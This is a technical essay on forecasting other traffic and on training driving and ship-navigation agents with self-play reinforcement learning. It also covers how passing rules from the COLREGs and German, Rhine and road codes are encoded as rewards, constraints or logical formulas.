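The constant-speed assumption fails when the car ahead brakes. Suppose two cars travel 25 m apart at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The gap isn't closing, so there is no time-to-collision. The leading car then brakes at 6 m/s². One second later the gap is 22 m and closing at 6 m/s, which gives a time-to-collision of 3.7 seconds. If the leading car keeps braking and the following car does nothing, they will collide in 1.9 seconds. Time-to-collision therefore overstates the remaining time by nearly a factor of two, just when the follower needs to react.

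A lane change also breaks the assumption of constant speed and course. Suppose a car in the next lane is 15 m ahead and 5 m/s slower. While it stays in that lane, it has no time-to-collision, and a two-dimensional closest point of approach (CPA) calculation predicts that the agent will pass it safely one lane apart. If the car drifts across at 1 m/s, it starts to overlap with the agent's path after about 1.7 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk to 6.5 m, and the time-to-collision is suddenly 1.3 seconds.

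Despite such failures, better forecasts made little difference to driving in a direct comparison. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, tested planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving that scores each trip from 0 to 100 for collisions, progress, comfort and similar qualities. One planner, PDM-Closed, uses no learning and generates 15 candidate paths along its lane by combining five target speeds with three sideways offsets. It checks these paths against constant-velocity forecasts of the other traffic and picks the best.

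The planner PDM-Closed scored 92.8 with constant-velocity forecasts on 1,118 mostly ordinary scenarios with recorded traffic. It scored 93.8 with the other cars' real future tracks and 41.1 with no forecasts, so constant-velocity forecasts provided about 98% of the gain from perfect ones. Planners with learned forecasts did no better with perfect ones in most cases, and one fell from 64.5 to 53.7. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that these planners make poor use of the forecasts they have.

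The simulator accounts for part of this result. A planner that keeps updating its forecasts uses each one only briefly, as the barge does in its 30-second cycle, but here the updates are much more frequent. *Driving is a Game* (2025) compared constant velocity with a learned model, LAformer, at 0.1 seconds, the forecast horizon it treats as most critical in nuPlan. Constant velocity was more accurate in every setting. But a car braking at 6 m/s² strays only 3 cm from its constant-velocity forecast in that time, so we can learn little about emergencies from this comparison. The paper also notes that nuPlan's responsive cars follow a simple formula for keeping their distance, which human drivers do not. When learned models drove the other cars more realistically, the advantage of constant velocity shrank.

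Planners have more room to improve in harder situations. On interPlan, a set of 80 scenarios with parked vehicles, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic, PDM-Closed scored 41.9 with constant-velocity forecasts and 30.6 with none. Every planner with learned forecasts scored lower when given perfect ones. But PDM-Closed's score rose to 63.7 when Distelzweig and colleagues added candidate paths into neighbouring lanes, which gave it more manoeuvres to choose from.

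## Traffic that reacts to the agent

Most forecasts of another vehicle's track leave out the agent's influence on it. Suppose a car has to move into a lane where the cars travel 25 m apart. If its planner forecasts that they all keep their speed, it will find no comfortable gap, now or later, and will wait until the lane clears. Human drivers signal, edge across and rely on the car behind to drop back. Similarly, the regulations for the lower Elbe oblige the slower vessel to make overtaking as easy as it can, so some of the room appears only once the faster vessel has begun to overtake.

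Reinforcement learning can learn how other drivers respond to the agent without a separate forecast. In the 2021 environment of Hart and colleagues, an obstacle's next position depends only on its present position and velocity. If the next position also depended on the agent's last action, the training algorithm would need no change, and the critic's estimates would come to include the other drivers' responses. But the agent learns only the responses that its simulator contains. If simulated drivers give way more readily than real ones, the agent will pull out in front of real drivers as it did in simulation.

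Researchers have three main sources of responsive traffic: hand-written rules, copies of the agent, and copies that training keeps close to recorded human driving.

### Rules for ships and cars

The ships around the agent in Waltz and colleagues' training follow a short script. By default, each ship steers along its own track. It leaves the track in two situations, and in both it considers only the vessel nearest to it:

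- Oncoming traffic: if the nearest vessel is coming the other way within 640 m, and they would pass less than about 23 m (two ship widths) apart, the ship steers 5° to starboard.
- Overtaking: if the nearest vessel is slower and within 640 m, and the ship is behind it or on its port side, the ship steers up to 8° to port of its track. The angle shrinks as it moves out, to 2° at 58 m from the track.

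These reactions are small. Suppose a ship at 1.8 m/s meets the agent head-on at 3 m/s and turns 5° when they are 640 m apart. The turn adds about 21 m to the passing distance, which leaves less than 10 m of water between two hulls 11.6 m wide. The script changes only the heading, so no ship slows down, and none makes room for a vessel overtaking it.

On average, one ship in five takes no avoiding action, so an episode with five ships contains at least one passive ship about two times in three. The agent's observation doesn't show which ships are passive, so a policy that relies on the other ship turning will sometimes incur the collision penalty. This should make the agent more cautious. But the passive ships still follow the river predictably, and the agent never meets a ship that turns to port in a head-on meeting.

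On roads, a common script is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000 in a study of traffic congestion. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and a is the strongest acceleration the driver uses. The desired gap s\* is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a preferred time gap T, and an extra margin when the car is closing in on the one ahead, which depends on a comfortable braking rate b. The exponent 4 is the usual choice. On an empty road the last term vanishes, and the car accelerates smoothly up to v₀. When the gap is much shorter than s\*, the last term dominates and the car brakes.

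For example, with v₀ = 30 m/s, T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², a car travelling at 25 m/s has a desired gap of 39.5 m. If the agent moves in 15 m ahead of it at the same speed, the formula gives 1 − 0.48 − 6.93, so the car brakes at 6.4 m/s². That is close to an emergency stop, although the gap isn't closing, and the car begins it at once because the formula has no reaction time. A human driver would more likely ease off the accelerator, or might not have noticed the agent yet. Before the agent enters the lane, the IDM car doesn't respond to it at all, because the formula includes only the vehicle ahead. An agent trained in such traffic learns that the car behind always brakes, however late and close the agent cuts in, and that edging over to signal its intention has no effect.

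The IDM sets only a car's speed, so simulators have to add steering. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes two solutions. In nuPlan, IDM cars follow the centre line of their lane. In Waymax, a simulator that uses recordings from Waymo's cars, they follow the path of the recorded driver. A Waymax car can slow down for the agent but never steer around it, and it may move sideways into the agent because the recorded driver changed lanes at that spot.

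### Copies of the agent

In self-play, copies of the same policy drive all or most of the vehicles. At first they steer at random and crash. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and nobody has to write rules for the other drivers. Every copy's experience also trains the same network, so a scene with a hundred copies yields a hundred times as much experience as a scene with one.

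Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple took this much further than earlier work. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world holds up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on one of eight synthetic maps, and a single network with six million parameters controls them all. A full training run takes just under ten days and covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. By comparison, Waltz and colleagues trained their planning agent for two million five-second steps, or 116 days of sailing.

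Gigaflow trains its policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Unlike TD3, PPO learns from fresh experience and limits how far each update can change the policy. Fresh experience suits self-play because stored experience would contain traffic driven by an earlier, worse policy. Most fresh experience is uneventful, such as driving straight between intersections, so Gigaflow discards up to 80% of it and learns from the moments when an action turned out better or worse than the critic estimated.

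Each vehicle has to reach a series of points on the map. The reward also includes terms for collisions, lane position, red lights, stop signs and harsh acceleration, and the program weights these terms randomly for each vehicle. Some vehicles therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives the weights of the vehicle it is driving but not the weights or destinations of the others. It has to cope with neighbours without knowing how they will drive, much as Waltz and colleagues' agent has to cope with ships that may or may not turn.

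In simulation, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. According to a later study from Tartu, the policy drove among copies of itself, and an incident meant a collision or leaving the road. The figure therefore measures how safely the copies drive around each other.

The tests with other traffic are more informative about how the policy handles strangers. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed 55.6% of them to unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, such as swerving into the agent. In another 41.7%, the agent was already in contact with something when the scenario began, typically a pedestrian. They judged only five collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan, they blamed none of the 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios on the policy. In four of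 them, pedestrians on fixed tracks walked into the car while it was stationary or taking evasive action. The researchers were judging their own system, but the pattern is plausible because scripted road users do drive and walk into things. The tests show that the policy copes with strangers who follow simple rules, but they did not include human drivers who respond to the car.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, applied self-play to real traffic scenes using much less computation. The scenes were nine-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each recording supplied the road, the starting position of each vehicle, and its goal, the place where its human driver ended up. One policy drove up to 64 vehicles in a scene. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.75 for a collision and another 0.75 for leaving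 the road. The network had only about 50,000 parameters, and training took a day on one GPU.

On 10,000 scenes held out from training, 99.8% of vehicles reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Without the vehicles that only had to stay where they were, the collision rate was 0.5% and the off-road rate 0.6%. At least one vehicle failed in about 9% of the scenes, and the agents crashed roughly once per 30 minutes of driving. Many of the worst failures happened in roundabouts, at crowded intersections and on fast highways, where vehicles have to make room for each other. The simulation left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. The researchers said it was unclear how closely their agents resembled human drivers.

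### Conventions that only the copies share

Resembling human drivers matters because many traffic problems have several equally good solutions, which work only if everyone picks the same one. Two vessels that meet head-on are the simplest case:

| | Vessel B turns to starboard | Vessel B turns to port |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel A turns to starboard | Safe pass | Collision |
| Vessel A turns to port | Collision | Safe pass |

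If the reward counts only collisions, two vessels meeting head-on do equally well by both turning to port or both turning to starboard. Self-play will settle on whichever turn becomes more common early in training, because each copy of the agent then gets more reward by making the same turn. If the copies settle on port, they will pass each other safely for millions of kilometres but collide with a skipper who follows the usual rule and turns to starboard. Testing the copies against each other cannot reveal this problem.

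Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such strategies "alien". They note that an agent instructed only to arrive safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. They also cite the cooperative card game Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy, where self-play agents developed conventions that worked among themselves but failed with human partners. Chess and Go don't have this problem, because a strong move remains strong whoever the opponent is.

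Gigaflow's policy did well among cars it had not encountered in training, which seems to contradict this concern, but its reward already includes many human conventions, such as lane-keeping and stopping at red lights. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms and argue that this approach takes a lot of work and breaks easily. It also helps only with conventions that someone has written into the reward. For others, such as who should go first through a narrow gap, self-play may still develop its own convention.

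### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues instead kept the reward bare, with 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and added a small amount of recorded human driving. They first trained a network called the anchor to imitate between 10 minutes and 30 hours of it. Then they trained a new policy through self-play and penalised it for straying from the anchor. Training minimises

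L = L_PPO + λ · E[D_KL(τ ‖ π)]

L_PPO is the ordinary self-play objective, τ is the anchor, and π is the policy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that τ and π assign to each possible action and is zero when they agree. If the only options were to brake or not, and the anchor braked 90% of the time, the divergence would be about 0.37 for a policy that braked 50% of the time and 1.76 for one that braked 10% of the time. The weight λ was 0.075. The average E is taken over the situations that the policy itself gets into, so the anchor influences the policy even in situations that are absent from the human data.

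With 30 minutes of human data, the anchor reached the goal without an accident in only 37% of scenes where it drove one car among recorded traffic. Self-play corrected most of its mistakes, and the anchor kept self-play from drifting towards a style unlike human driving. In ordinary scenes with recorded traffic, pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of cases, compared with 0.7% for self-play with 30 minutes of human data and 1.6% for a leading imitation method that learned from 52 days of human driving. However, adding the 30 minutes of data raised the share of trips that left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%. Ten minutes of data was too little, since it lowered at-fault collisions to 1.4% but raised total collisions from 2.7% to 3.9%.

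The researchers also varied the number of maps, meaning recorded scenes that supply roads, starting positions and goals, from 10 to 50,000. They tested the resulting policies on 200 especially busy scenes, once with IDM cars and once with cars that repeated their recorded tracks. The table gives the share of runs with a collision that the agent caused:

| Maps in training | Human driving data | IDM traffic | Recorded traffic |
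|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 42.8% | 46.2% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 33.1% | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | None | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| 50,000 | None | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 50,000 | 30 minutes | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 50,000 | 30 hours | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Going from 10 maps to 1,000 helped far more than any amount of human data. With plentiful maps, human data nearly halved the collisions with recorded traffic but helped less with IDM cars. With 10,000 maps, 30 minutes of data made no clear difference to collisions with IDM cars (3.5% against 3.2%, each uncertain by about 0.4 points). This makes sense because an anchor teaches the agent to fit in with humans, and IDM cars don't drive like humans. Recorded cars drive like humans but can't respond to the agent, and some collisions happened because a recorded car cut in abruptly.

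In a further experiment, Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only among recorded cars. Among such cars, these policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of cases, fewer than any self-play policy. When copies of these policies drove together, the rate was 0.8 to 1.2%. An agent trained only among cars that ignore it doesn't learn to deal with cars that adjust to it.

Human data also changed how the agents drove. Pure self-play agents finished a scene in 38 steps of 0.1 seconds on average, while agents with an anchor took 64. The pure self-play agents hurried because the discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces the value of later rewards. A goal reward of 1 is worth 0.68 at the start if it arrives after 38 steps and 0.53 if it arrives after 64. Human drivers have no such incentive to save fractions of a second. The pure self-play agents' crashes were also more severe. In 23% of their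 at-fault collisions, the impact changed the agent's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), the level above which serious injuries become much more likely. With the anchor, this share was 2%.

*SPACeR* (2025) had earlier used a much larger source of human behaviour. In its self-play, a large model of human driving, trained on the full Waymo dataset, supplies part of the reward by rating how human-like the agents' actions are. Cornelisse and colleagues note that its pedestrians and cyclists repeated recorded human tracks during training, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the model. *SHRED* (2026) mentions NOMAD, a system that uses self-play to study how well policies carry over to new maps. *SHRED* also criticises Gigaflow for giving every road user the same physics, so that a pedestrian moves like a small car and can't step sideways. The system in *SHRED* gives cars,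 cyclists and pedestrians their own physics, rewards and goals, without any human data.

### What emerged and what broke in Tartu

A research group at the University of Tartu in Estonia plans to run a self-play policy on a real car in the city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's training method but used a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode places 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in an area 200 m square, along with parked vehicles and pedestrians who walk along fixed tracks. The reward weights vary from vehicle to vehicle, as in Gigaflow. The better of their two networks, a Transformer, has about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and was trained on 57 years of simulated driving.

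The Tartu Transformer policy scored 29 out of 100 on the standard test routes in CARLA, far below Gigaflow's 93. In Waymax, it collided in 2.2% of scenarios, compared with 0.4% for Gigaflow. It lost most of its CARLA points by breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes. Its rate of collisions with vehicles and pedestrians was similar to Gigaflow's across three sets of routes. The CARLA comparison also favours Gigaflow a little, because Gigaflow trained on variants of CARLA's maps, which the Tartu policy had never seen.

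**Choosing the turning lane.** The researchers built 128 situations in which a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane. It changed lanes in time in all but one, although no reward term specifically covers turning lanes. For right turns, the car usually started moving over at once and did so gradually. For left turns, it waited until one to three seconds before the turn, which could alarm the drivers behind it.

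In 63 situations at intersections and roundabouts, one copy of the policy drove along the main road while another approached a yield line on a side road. They would have collided at constant speed, but no collisions occurred. The car on the main road had priority, yet it gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the yield lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63 situations. The copies had learned to decide who goes first from their positions and speeds, and ignored the rule that human drivers use. In mixed traffic, such a car might pull out of a side road in front of a driver who has priority and does not intend to brake.

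When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of 64 cases. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and passed in front in 15%. Passing close behind is safe in a simulator where pedestrians never hesitate or turn back, but it is risky with real pedestrians, who may do either.

The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the intersection and penalises any vehicle that touches it. The car sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike this simulator, also penalises cars that have crossed the line but are not fully in the intersection when the light turns red.

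Sisask and colleagues deliberately set no penalty for crossing stop lines, because most stop lines in Tartu mark places to yield. No other vehicle was in the way in 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, but in 14% the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Sometimes the policy pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, and then neither moved again. CARLA's scripted driver had no rule for backing down, and the policy didn't resolve the standoff either. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate among the reasons for their lower scores.

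In the training data, vehicles with a very low collision penalty (a weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs would include one by chance. The other driver's level of caution made little difference.

It is unclear whether more training would fix these faults. Sisask and colleagues suggest longer training and larger networks, but larger networks were hardly better in their early experiments. They also can't explain why Gigaflow ran so few red lights with what appears to be a very similar reward. Some faults look easy to fix by hand, for instance with a penalty for being in the intersection while the light is red. Yielding is harder because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has yielded, so they can't reward it. They propose adding human driving data, as Cornelisse and colleagues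 did.

### A single learner on the river

In Waltz and colleagues' simulator, only one vessel learns, and a script steers the others. The design would allow self-play, with one policy steering every ship on the river, because the network accepts any number of nearby ships as input, described relative to the vessel it steers. Without further reward terms, the copies could learn to pass oncoming ships on either side, though the existing penalties for overtaking on the wrong side and for crossing the opposing track would partly limit this choice.

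Human data could further narrow the gap between simulated and real traffic. Half an hour of driving at ten decisions per second contains 18,000 decisions. A barge that decides every 20 seconds would take 100 hours to make as many, and a month of AIS data from a busy waterway contains far more. But AIS records only where the vessels went. If two skippers agree by radiotelephone to pass starboard to starboard, the data show the unusual pass but not the agreement. A policy trained to stay close to such data could copy the manoeuvre when nobody has agreed to it.

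## Passing rules in simulators and in traffic law

Agents learn passing-side conventions through the reward, and the size of the penalty determines when they will break them. In the 2021 environment of Hart and colleagues, a wrong-side pass is penalized as heavily as a collision. If other traffic blocks the permitted side, the agent gains nothing by passing safely on the other side instead of colliding. A human skipper would take the safe pass and would be legally justified in doing so.

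### The cost of a wrong pass in the Elbe simulation

Waltz and colleagues make the side depend on the encounter. At every step, their program checks each other ship and records a violation if three conditions hold at once:

1. The ships are close. The limit is 926 m if the agent is directly ahead or astern of the other ship, 463 m if it is directly to the side, and in between at other angles.
2. They travel the same way, meaning that their headings differ by less than 90°.
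3. The agent is in the wrong place. Either it is faster than the other ship and lies behind it on its starboard side, or it is slower than every ship going its way and lies ahead of the other ship on that ship's port side, where it blocks the proper overtaking route.

In symbols, the violation Vᵢ for ship i is 1 if

dᵢ ≤ g(βᵢ) and |Δψᵢ| < 90° and [(U > Uᵢ and 90° ≤ βᵢ ≤ 180°) or (S and 270° ≤ βᵢ < 360°)]

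and 0 otherwise. Here dᵢ is the distance between the ships, g is the distance limit, Δψᵢ is the difference in heading, and U and Uᵢ are the speeds of the agent and the other ship. βᵢ is the direction of the agent as seen from the other ship, clockwise from its bow, so 90° is straight out to starboard and 180° is dead astern. S means that every ship going the agent's way is faster than the agent.

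The rule term is one of five terms in the reward. In the table, y is the distance from the planned route in metres, χ the course error in radians, and a the action between −1 and 1.

| Part | Value per step | Weight | Largest effect per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from route | exp(−2y/128) | 4/19 | +0.21 |
| Course error | exp(−4χ) | 1/19 | +0.05 |
| Collision | −10 for each ship hit, grounding or crossing of the opposing track, and up to −1 for closeness | 6/19 | −3.16 per event, −0.32 for closeness |
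| Traffic rules | −2 for each ship with Vᵢ = 1 | 6/19 | −0.63 per ship |
| Comfort | −a² | 2/19 | −0.11 |

One violation reduces the reward by 12/19, or 0.63, per step. That is 2.4 times the maximum combined reward from the two path terms and six times the penalty for the sharpest turn. An agent in the wrong place has a net loss of at least 0.37 per step even if it follows its route perfectly. Passing on the port side at 100 m from the route reduces the path reward by only about 0.17 per step, so the reward favors the detour.

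A safe pass on the wrong side can be penalised almost as heavily as a collision. One step of collision carries the same penalty as five steps of violation, but overtaking takes a long time. An agent at 3 m/s that starts 600 m behind a ship at 1.8 m/s, slightly to starboard of its wake, needs 500 seconds, or 100 steps, to draw level and receives a total penalty of about 63. The agent's ship domain is about 140 m long, so sailing straight through the other ship would take about 23 steps of collision and add about 73 in collision penalties. The agent can avoid both penalties as long as the port side is open.

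The rule term also penalises the agent for its position, whatever it is doing. It already penalises an agent 900 m behind a slower ship and a little to the right of its wake, although the agent may only be keeping to the right of the fairway, as the law requires. The penalty stops once the agent draws level with the slower ship, halfway through the overtaking manoeuvre.

### What the sea rules require

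The 1972 regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) are the basis for most waterway rules. Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020), in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model ship 1.26 m long in a simulated Norwegian fjord to follow them. Vekinis and Perantonis (2023), in *Aeolus Ocean*, did the same with a motorboat about 8 m long in a simulated ocean with weather and darkness. Three rules cover encounters between two power-driven vessels in sight of each other:

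- Head-on (Rule 14): both vessels turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. A crew in doubt must assume that the encounter is head-on.
- Crossing (Rule 15): the vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way and, if circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead.
- Overtaking (Rule 13): a vessel that comes up from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam must keep clear until it is well past. The rule does not prescribe a side.

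Under Rule 17, the vessel with priority must at first hold its course and speed, so the constant-velocity assumption sometimes matches what the law requires. But this vessel may manoeuvre once the other is clearly failing to give way, and must do so when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. A straight-line forecast is therefore most likely to fail late in a dangerous encounter.

Meyer and colleagues avoid these roles by making their agent give way in every encounter. They cite Rule 18, which protects vessels restricted in their ability to manoeuvre, on the grounds that the agent is much smaller than the ships it meets. In the COLREGs, however, that status depends on a vessel's work, such as dredging or laying cable, not on its size. An agent trained this way also never learns to hold its course when another crew expects it to.

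Rule 8 requires a crew to act in ample time and "with due regard to the observance of good seamanship". A turn should be large enough for the other vessel to notice, and crews should avoid a succession of small alterations. The comfort term in Waltz and colleagues' reward, however, favours small alterations because it squares the action. One turn of 10° incurs a penalty of 0.105, while ten turns of 1° incur 0.0105 in total. The term produces smooth paths, but another crew may not realise for some time that the agent is turning.

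Rule 2 limits all the others. It holds crews responsible for neglecting any precaution required by ordinary seamanship or special circumstances, and it allows for departing from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A crew that makes every prescribed turn can still be at fault if it hits another vessel. No reward term corresponds directly to good seamanship, and an agent trained only on Rules 13 to 15 learns the standard cases but not this general duty.

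The text of the rules also varies between papers. Vekinis and Perantonis quote Rule 14 with the opening words "Unless otherwise agreed", which are missing from Meyer and colleagues' version. The words come from the American rules for inland waters, where crews often agree on a pass by radio or whistle.

### The lower Elbe is a maritime waterway

Waltz and colleagues use the lower Elbe as their inland case, but it falls under Germany's regulation for maritime waterways, the *Seeschifffahrtsstraßen-Ordnung*. The text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the federal justice ministry, supplements the COLREGs and in places replaces them. It is much more conditional than the reward:

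| German regulation | Elbe simulator |
|---|---|
| Overtake on the port side, or on the starboard side if circumstances require it | Penalty for every approach on the starboard side |
| No overtaking in narrow places or blind bends, near certain ferries, or around locks | No such bans |
| If overtaking is safe only with the other vessel's help, obtain its clear consent first | No communication |
| Slow down or keep far enough away to avoid dangerous suction and any risk to oncoming traffic | Fixed speed, no suction between hulls, penalty for closeness |
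| The slower vessel makes overtaking as easy as possible | Penalty for blocking the port side, unless another ship going the same way is slower than the agent |
| Vessels meeting head-on in the fairway turn to starboard | No rule term; scripted ships turn to starboard, and crossing the opposing track costs as much as a collision |

The exception in the fifth row applies when an agent is overtaking one ship while a faster one overtakes it. The agent should be to port of the slower ship, but making room for the faster one would push it back to starboard, so the program drops the duty to make room. A skipper would finish overtaking and then make room.

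The German regulation also reverses priority in some crossings. Suppose a tanker follows the fairway and a small cargo vessel crosses from its starboard side. Under Rule 15, the tanker gives way. On the Elbe, vessels that follow the fairway have priority over those that cross it, enter it, turn in it or leave a berth, so the cargo vessel must wait. If a policy trained on Rule 15 steers the cargo vessel, the vessel will hold its course in front of a tanker whose crew expects it to wait. If such a policy steers the tanker, both vessels may give way.

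Where a waterway may be too narrow for two vessels to pass, the vessel travelling with the current goes first and the other waits outside the narrow section. On a tidal river, priority therefore changes with the tide. Waltz and colleagues' planning agent cannot apply this rule because it does not observe the current and cannot stop.

### Choosing a side on the Rhine

The Rhine has its own police regulations, which date back to 1850. They cover meeting, crossing, overtaking, lights and signs, according to *Police of navigation / traffic rules*, a page of the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine (CCNR). When two vessels meet there, the one heading upstream chooses the side on which they pass and must leave the other a suitable path. It gives no signal to pass port to port. To pass starboard to starboard, it shows a light-blue board with a flashing white light on its starboard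 side. The vessel heading downstream repeats the signal and follows the choice. Crews commonly confirm the arrangement over ship-to-ship radio.

This makes sense on a river with a strong current. Vessels heading upstream look for slower water, often on the inside of bends, and a vessel heading downstream needs far more distance to stop. The American inland rules are the opposite for the Mississippi and connected rivers, where the downstream vessel has priority and proposes the side.

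On the Elbe, crews may arrange overtaking by radio if they can identify each other beyond doubt, reach a clear agreement, and choose a channel on which, as far as possible, all affected vessels can listen, and if the traffic situation allows it. Otherwise they must use the signals in the COLREGs. On certain announced stretches, vessels may keep to the left of the fairway and turn to port for oncoming traffic, provided they announce it.

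Passing rules differ between waterways. In the Lake Constance regulations, Gesetze Bayern's *Artikel 10.04 Begegnen und Überholen* requires vessels that meet to turn to starboard, or to port with a sound signal if starboard is impossible. In the German inland code, gesetze.legal's *§ 15.07 BinSchStrO* prohibits overtaking on a group of canals, with exceptions that include the enlarged stretches of the Mittelland Canal. UNECE's *Comparison Document for CEVNI/DFND/RPNR/SNSR* (2008) lists the differences between the European inland code and the rules for the Danube, the Rhine and the Sava.

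Putting the Elbe's overtaking rule into the reward therefore trains an agent only for the Elbe. The 2021 environment of Hart and colleagues suits the Rhine better in one respect, because it assigns a passing side to each obstacle and the policy only has to follow it. A separate program could determine the side from the local regulations, the blue board and the radio agreement, and give it to the policy as an input. The policy would not need retraining at every border, provided it had been trained on both sides in all kinds of encounters. Waltz and colleagues' agent receives seven numbers for each ship, none of which encodes the passing side.

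### Rules on the road

German drivers normally overtake on the left, but *§ 5 StVO 2013* (Gesetze im Internet), the overtaking section of the road code, lists several exceptions. Drivers must pass on the right of a car that has signalled a left turn and moved over. They must also pass trams on the right unless the tracks are too far to that side, though on a one-way carriageway they may pass trams on either side. Cyclists may pass waiting cars on the right if there is enough room and they ride slowly and with special care. A penalty based only on position would also apply to these legal passes on the right.

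At a German junction without signs or lights, the driver coming from the right goes first. This resembles Rule 15, but a car can wait at the junction, so the driver giving way rarely has to change path.

Sometimes drivers cannot proceed without breaking a rule. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane beside a solid centre line, a driver has to cross the line or wait for the tow truck. A fixed penalty for crossing still lets an agent pass the lorry. Suppose the penalty is 1 and each step of progress earns a reward of 0.02. Ignoring discounting, crossing increases the total reward whenever it saves more than 50 steps. The agent will then also cross the line to pass a slow tractor if this saves enough steps, which the law does not excuse. To separate the two cases, the reward would have to depend on the reason for crossing.

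### Penalties, constraints and formulas

A rule can instead be a hard constraint, which removes forbidden options before the program chooses. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, do this in a planner that does not learn. For each vessel whose closest point of approach is too near in time and distance, the planner calculates the cone of velocities that would lead to a collision. The two edges of the cone correspond to passing on either side, and the COLREGs determine which edge counts. The planner then solves

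minimise ‖v − v_ref‖ subject to nᵢ · (v − v₀ᵢ) ≥ 0 for each vessel i

where v is the new velocity, v_ref the velocity the vessel would choose without traffic, v₀ᵢ a point on the chosen edge, and nᵢ an arrow pointing away from the cone. Limits on speed and circles covering shallow water add further constraints.

Two vessels approach head-on at 3 m/s each, 900 m apart, and need 50 m between their centres. The cone extends 3.2° to each side of the line between them. The planner selects the starboard edge and turns the vessel by about 6.4°. An equal turn to port would, by itself, be just as safe, but the constraint rules it out. An agent with a penalty instead of the constraint could choose port if its route led that way.

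The constraint applies to the velocity the planner selects, but the vessel needs time to reach it, and until then its actual velocity may still lie inside the cone. The calculation also assumes that other vessels keep their velocity, although Patil and colleagues widen the cones to allow for errors in measured position and speed.

If no velocity satisfies all constraints, their planner stops the vessel. Rule 8 requires crews to slow down or stop if necessary, but a loaded barge travelling downstream may need 480 m to stop, and stopping does not help if the other vessel keeps coming. If shallow water blocks the starboard side while the port side is clear, the planner stops the vessel, whereas Rule 2 would allow it to pass to port if necessary to avoid immediate danger.

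Neither method matches how the law ranks these duties. A penalty lets the agent break a rule for convenience, and a rigid constraint prevents it from breaking the rule even for safety. An agent would follow the law more closely if it first looked for a manoeuvre that is both safe and within the rules, and broke a rule only if there is no such manoeuvre. A planner could do this by solving its problem again without the side constraints. For a learned policy, a separate filter could apply the same ranking when blocking forbidden actions at run time.

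Researchers can also write rules as logical formulas about a whole encounter. For example, a formula might require a vessel to turn at least 10° to starboard within 60 seconds of the start of any head-on encounter. Such a formula can return a score as well as true or false. Here the score is the largest starboard turn in that time, in degrees, minus 10, so a 14° turn scores +4 and a 7° turn scores −3. A trip's score is its lowest encounter score, so good encounters cannot make up for a bad one, whereas they can when rewards are summed. The 2025 work on falsification-driven reinforcement learning for ships uses formulas of this kind to search for encounters in which the policy breaks a rule.

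COLREGs Rule 16 requires "early and substantial action" without giving a time or an angle, so whoever writes the formula must choose the thresholds. The same 8° turn fails the formula above but would pass one with a threshold of 5°.

### Measuring compliance

Waltz and colleagues judged compliance by looking at plotted tracks. They staged six kinds of encounter, each on a straight stretch, a left bend and a right bend, and then tested the agent in recorded Elbe traffic at three speeds. In the tracks, the agent overtook a line of four ships on their port side, moved slightly to starboard for a faster vessel, and turned to starboard for oncoming ships. These are good signs, but they report no rate of violations, so it is unclear how often the agent broke a rule in encounters that the plots do not show.

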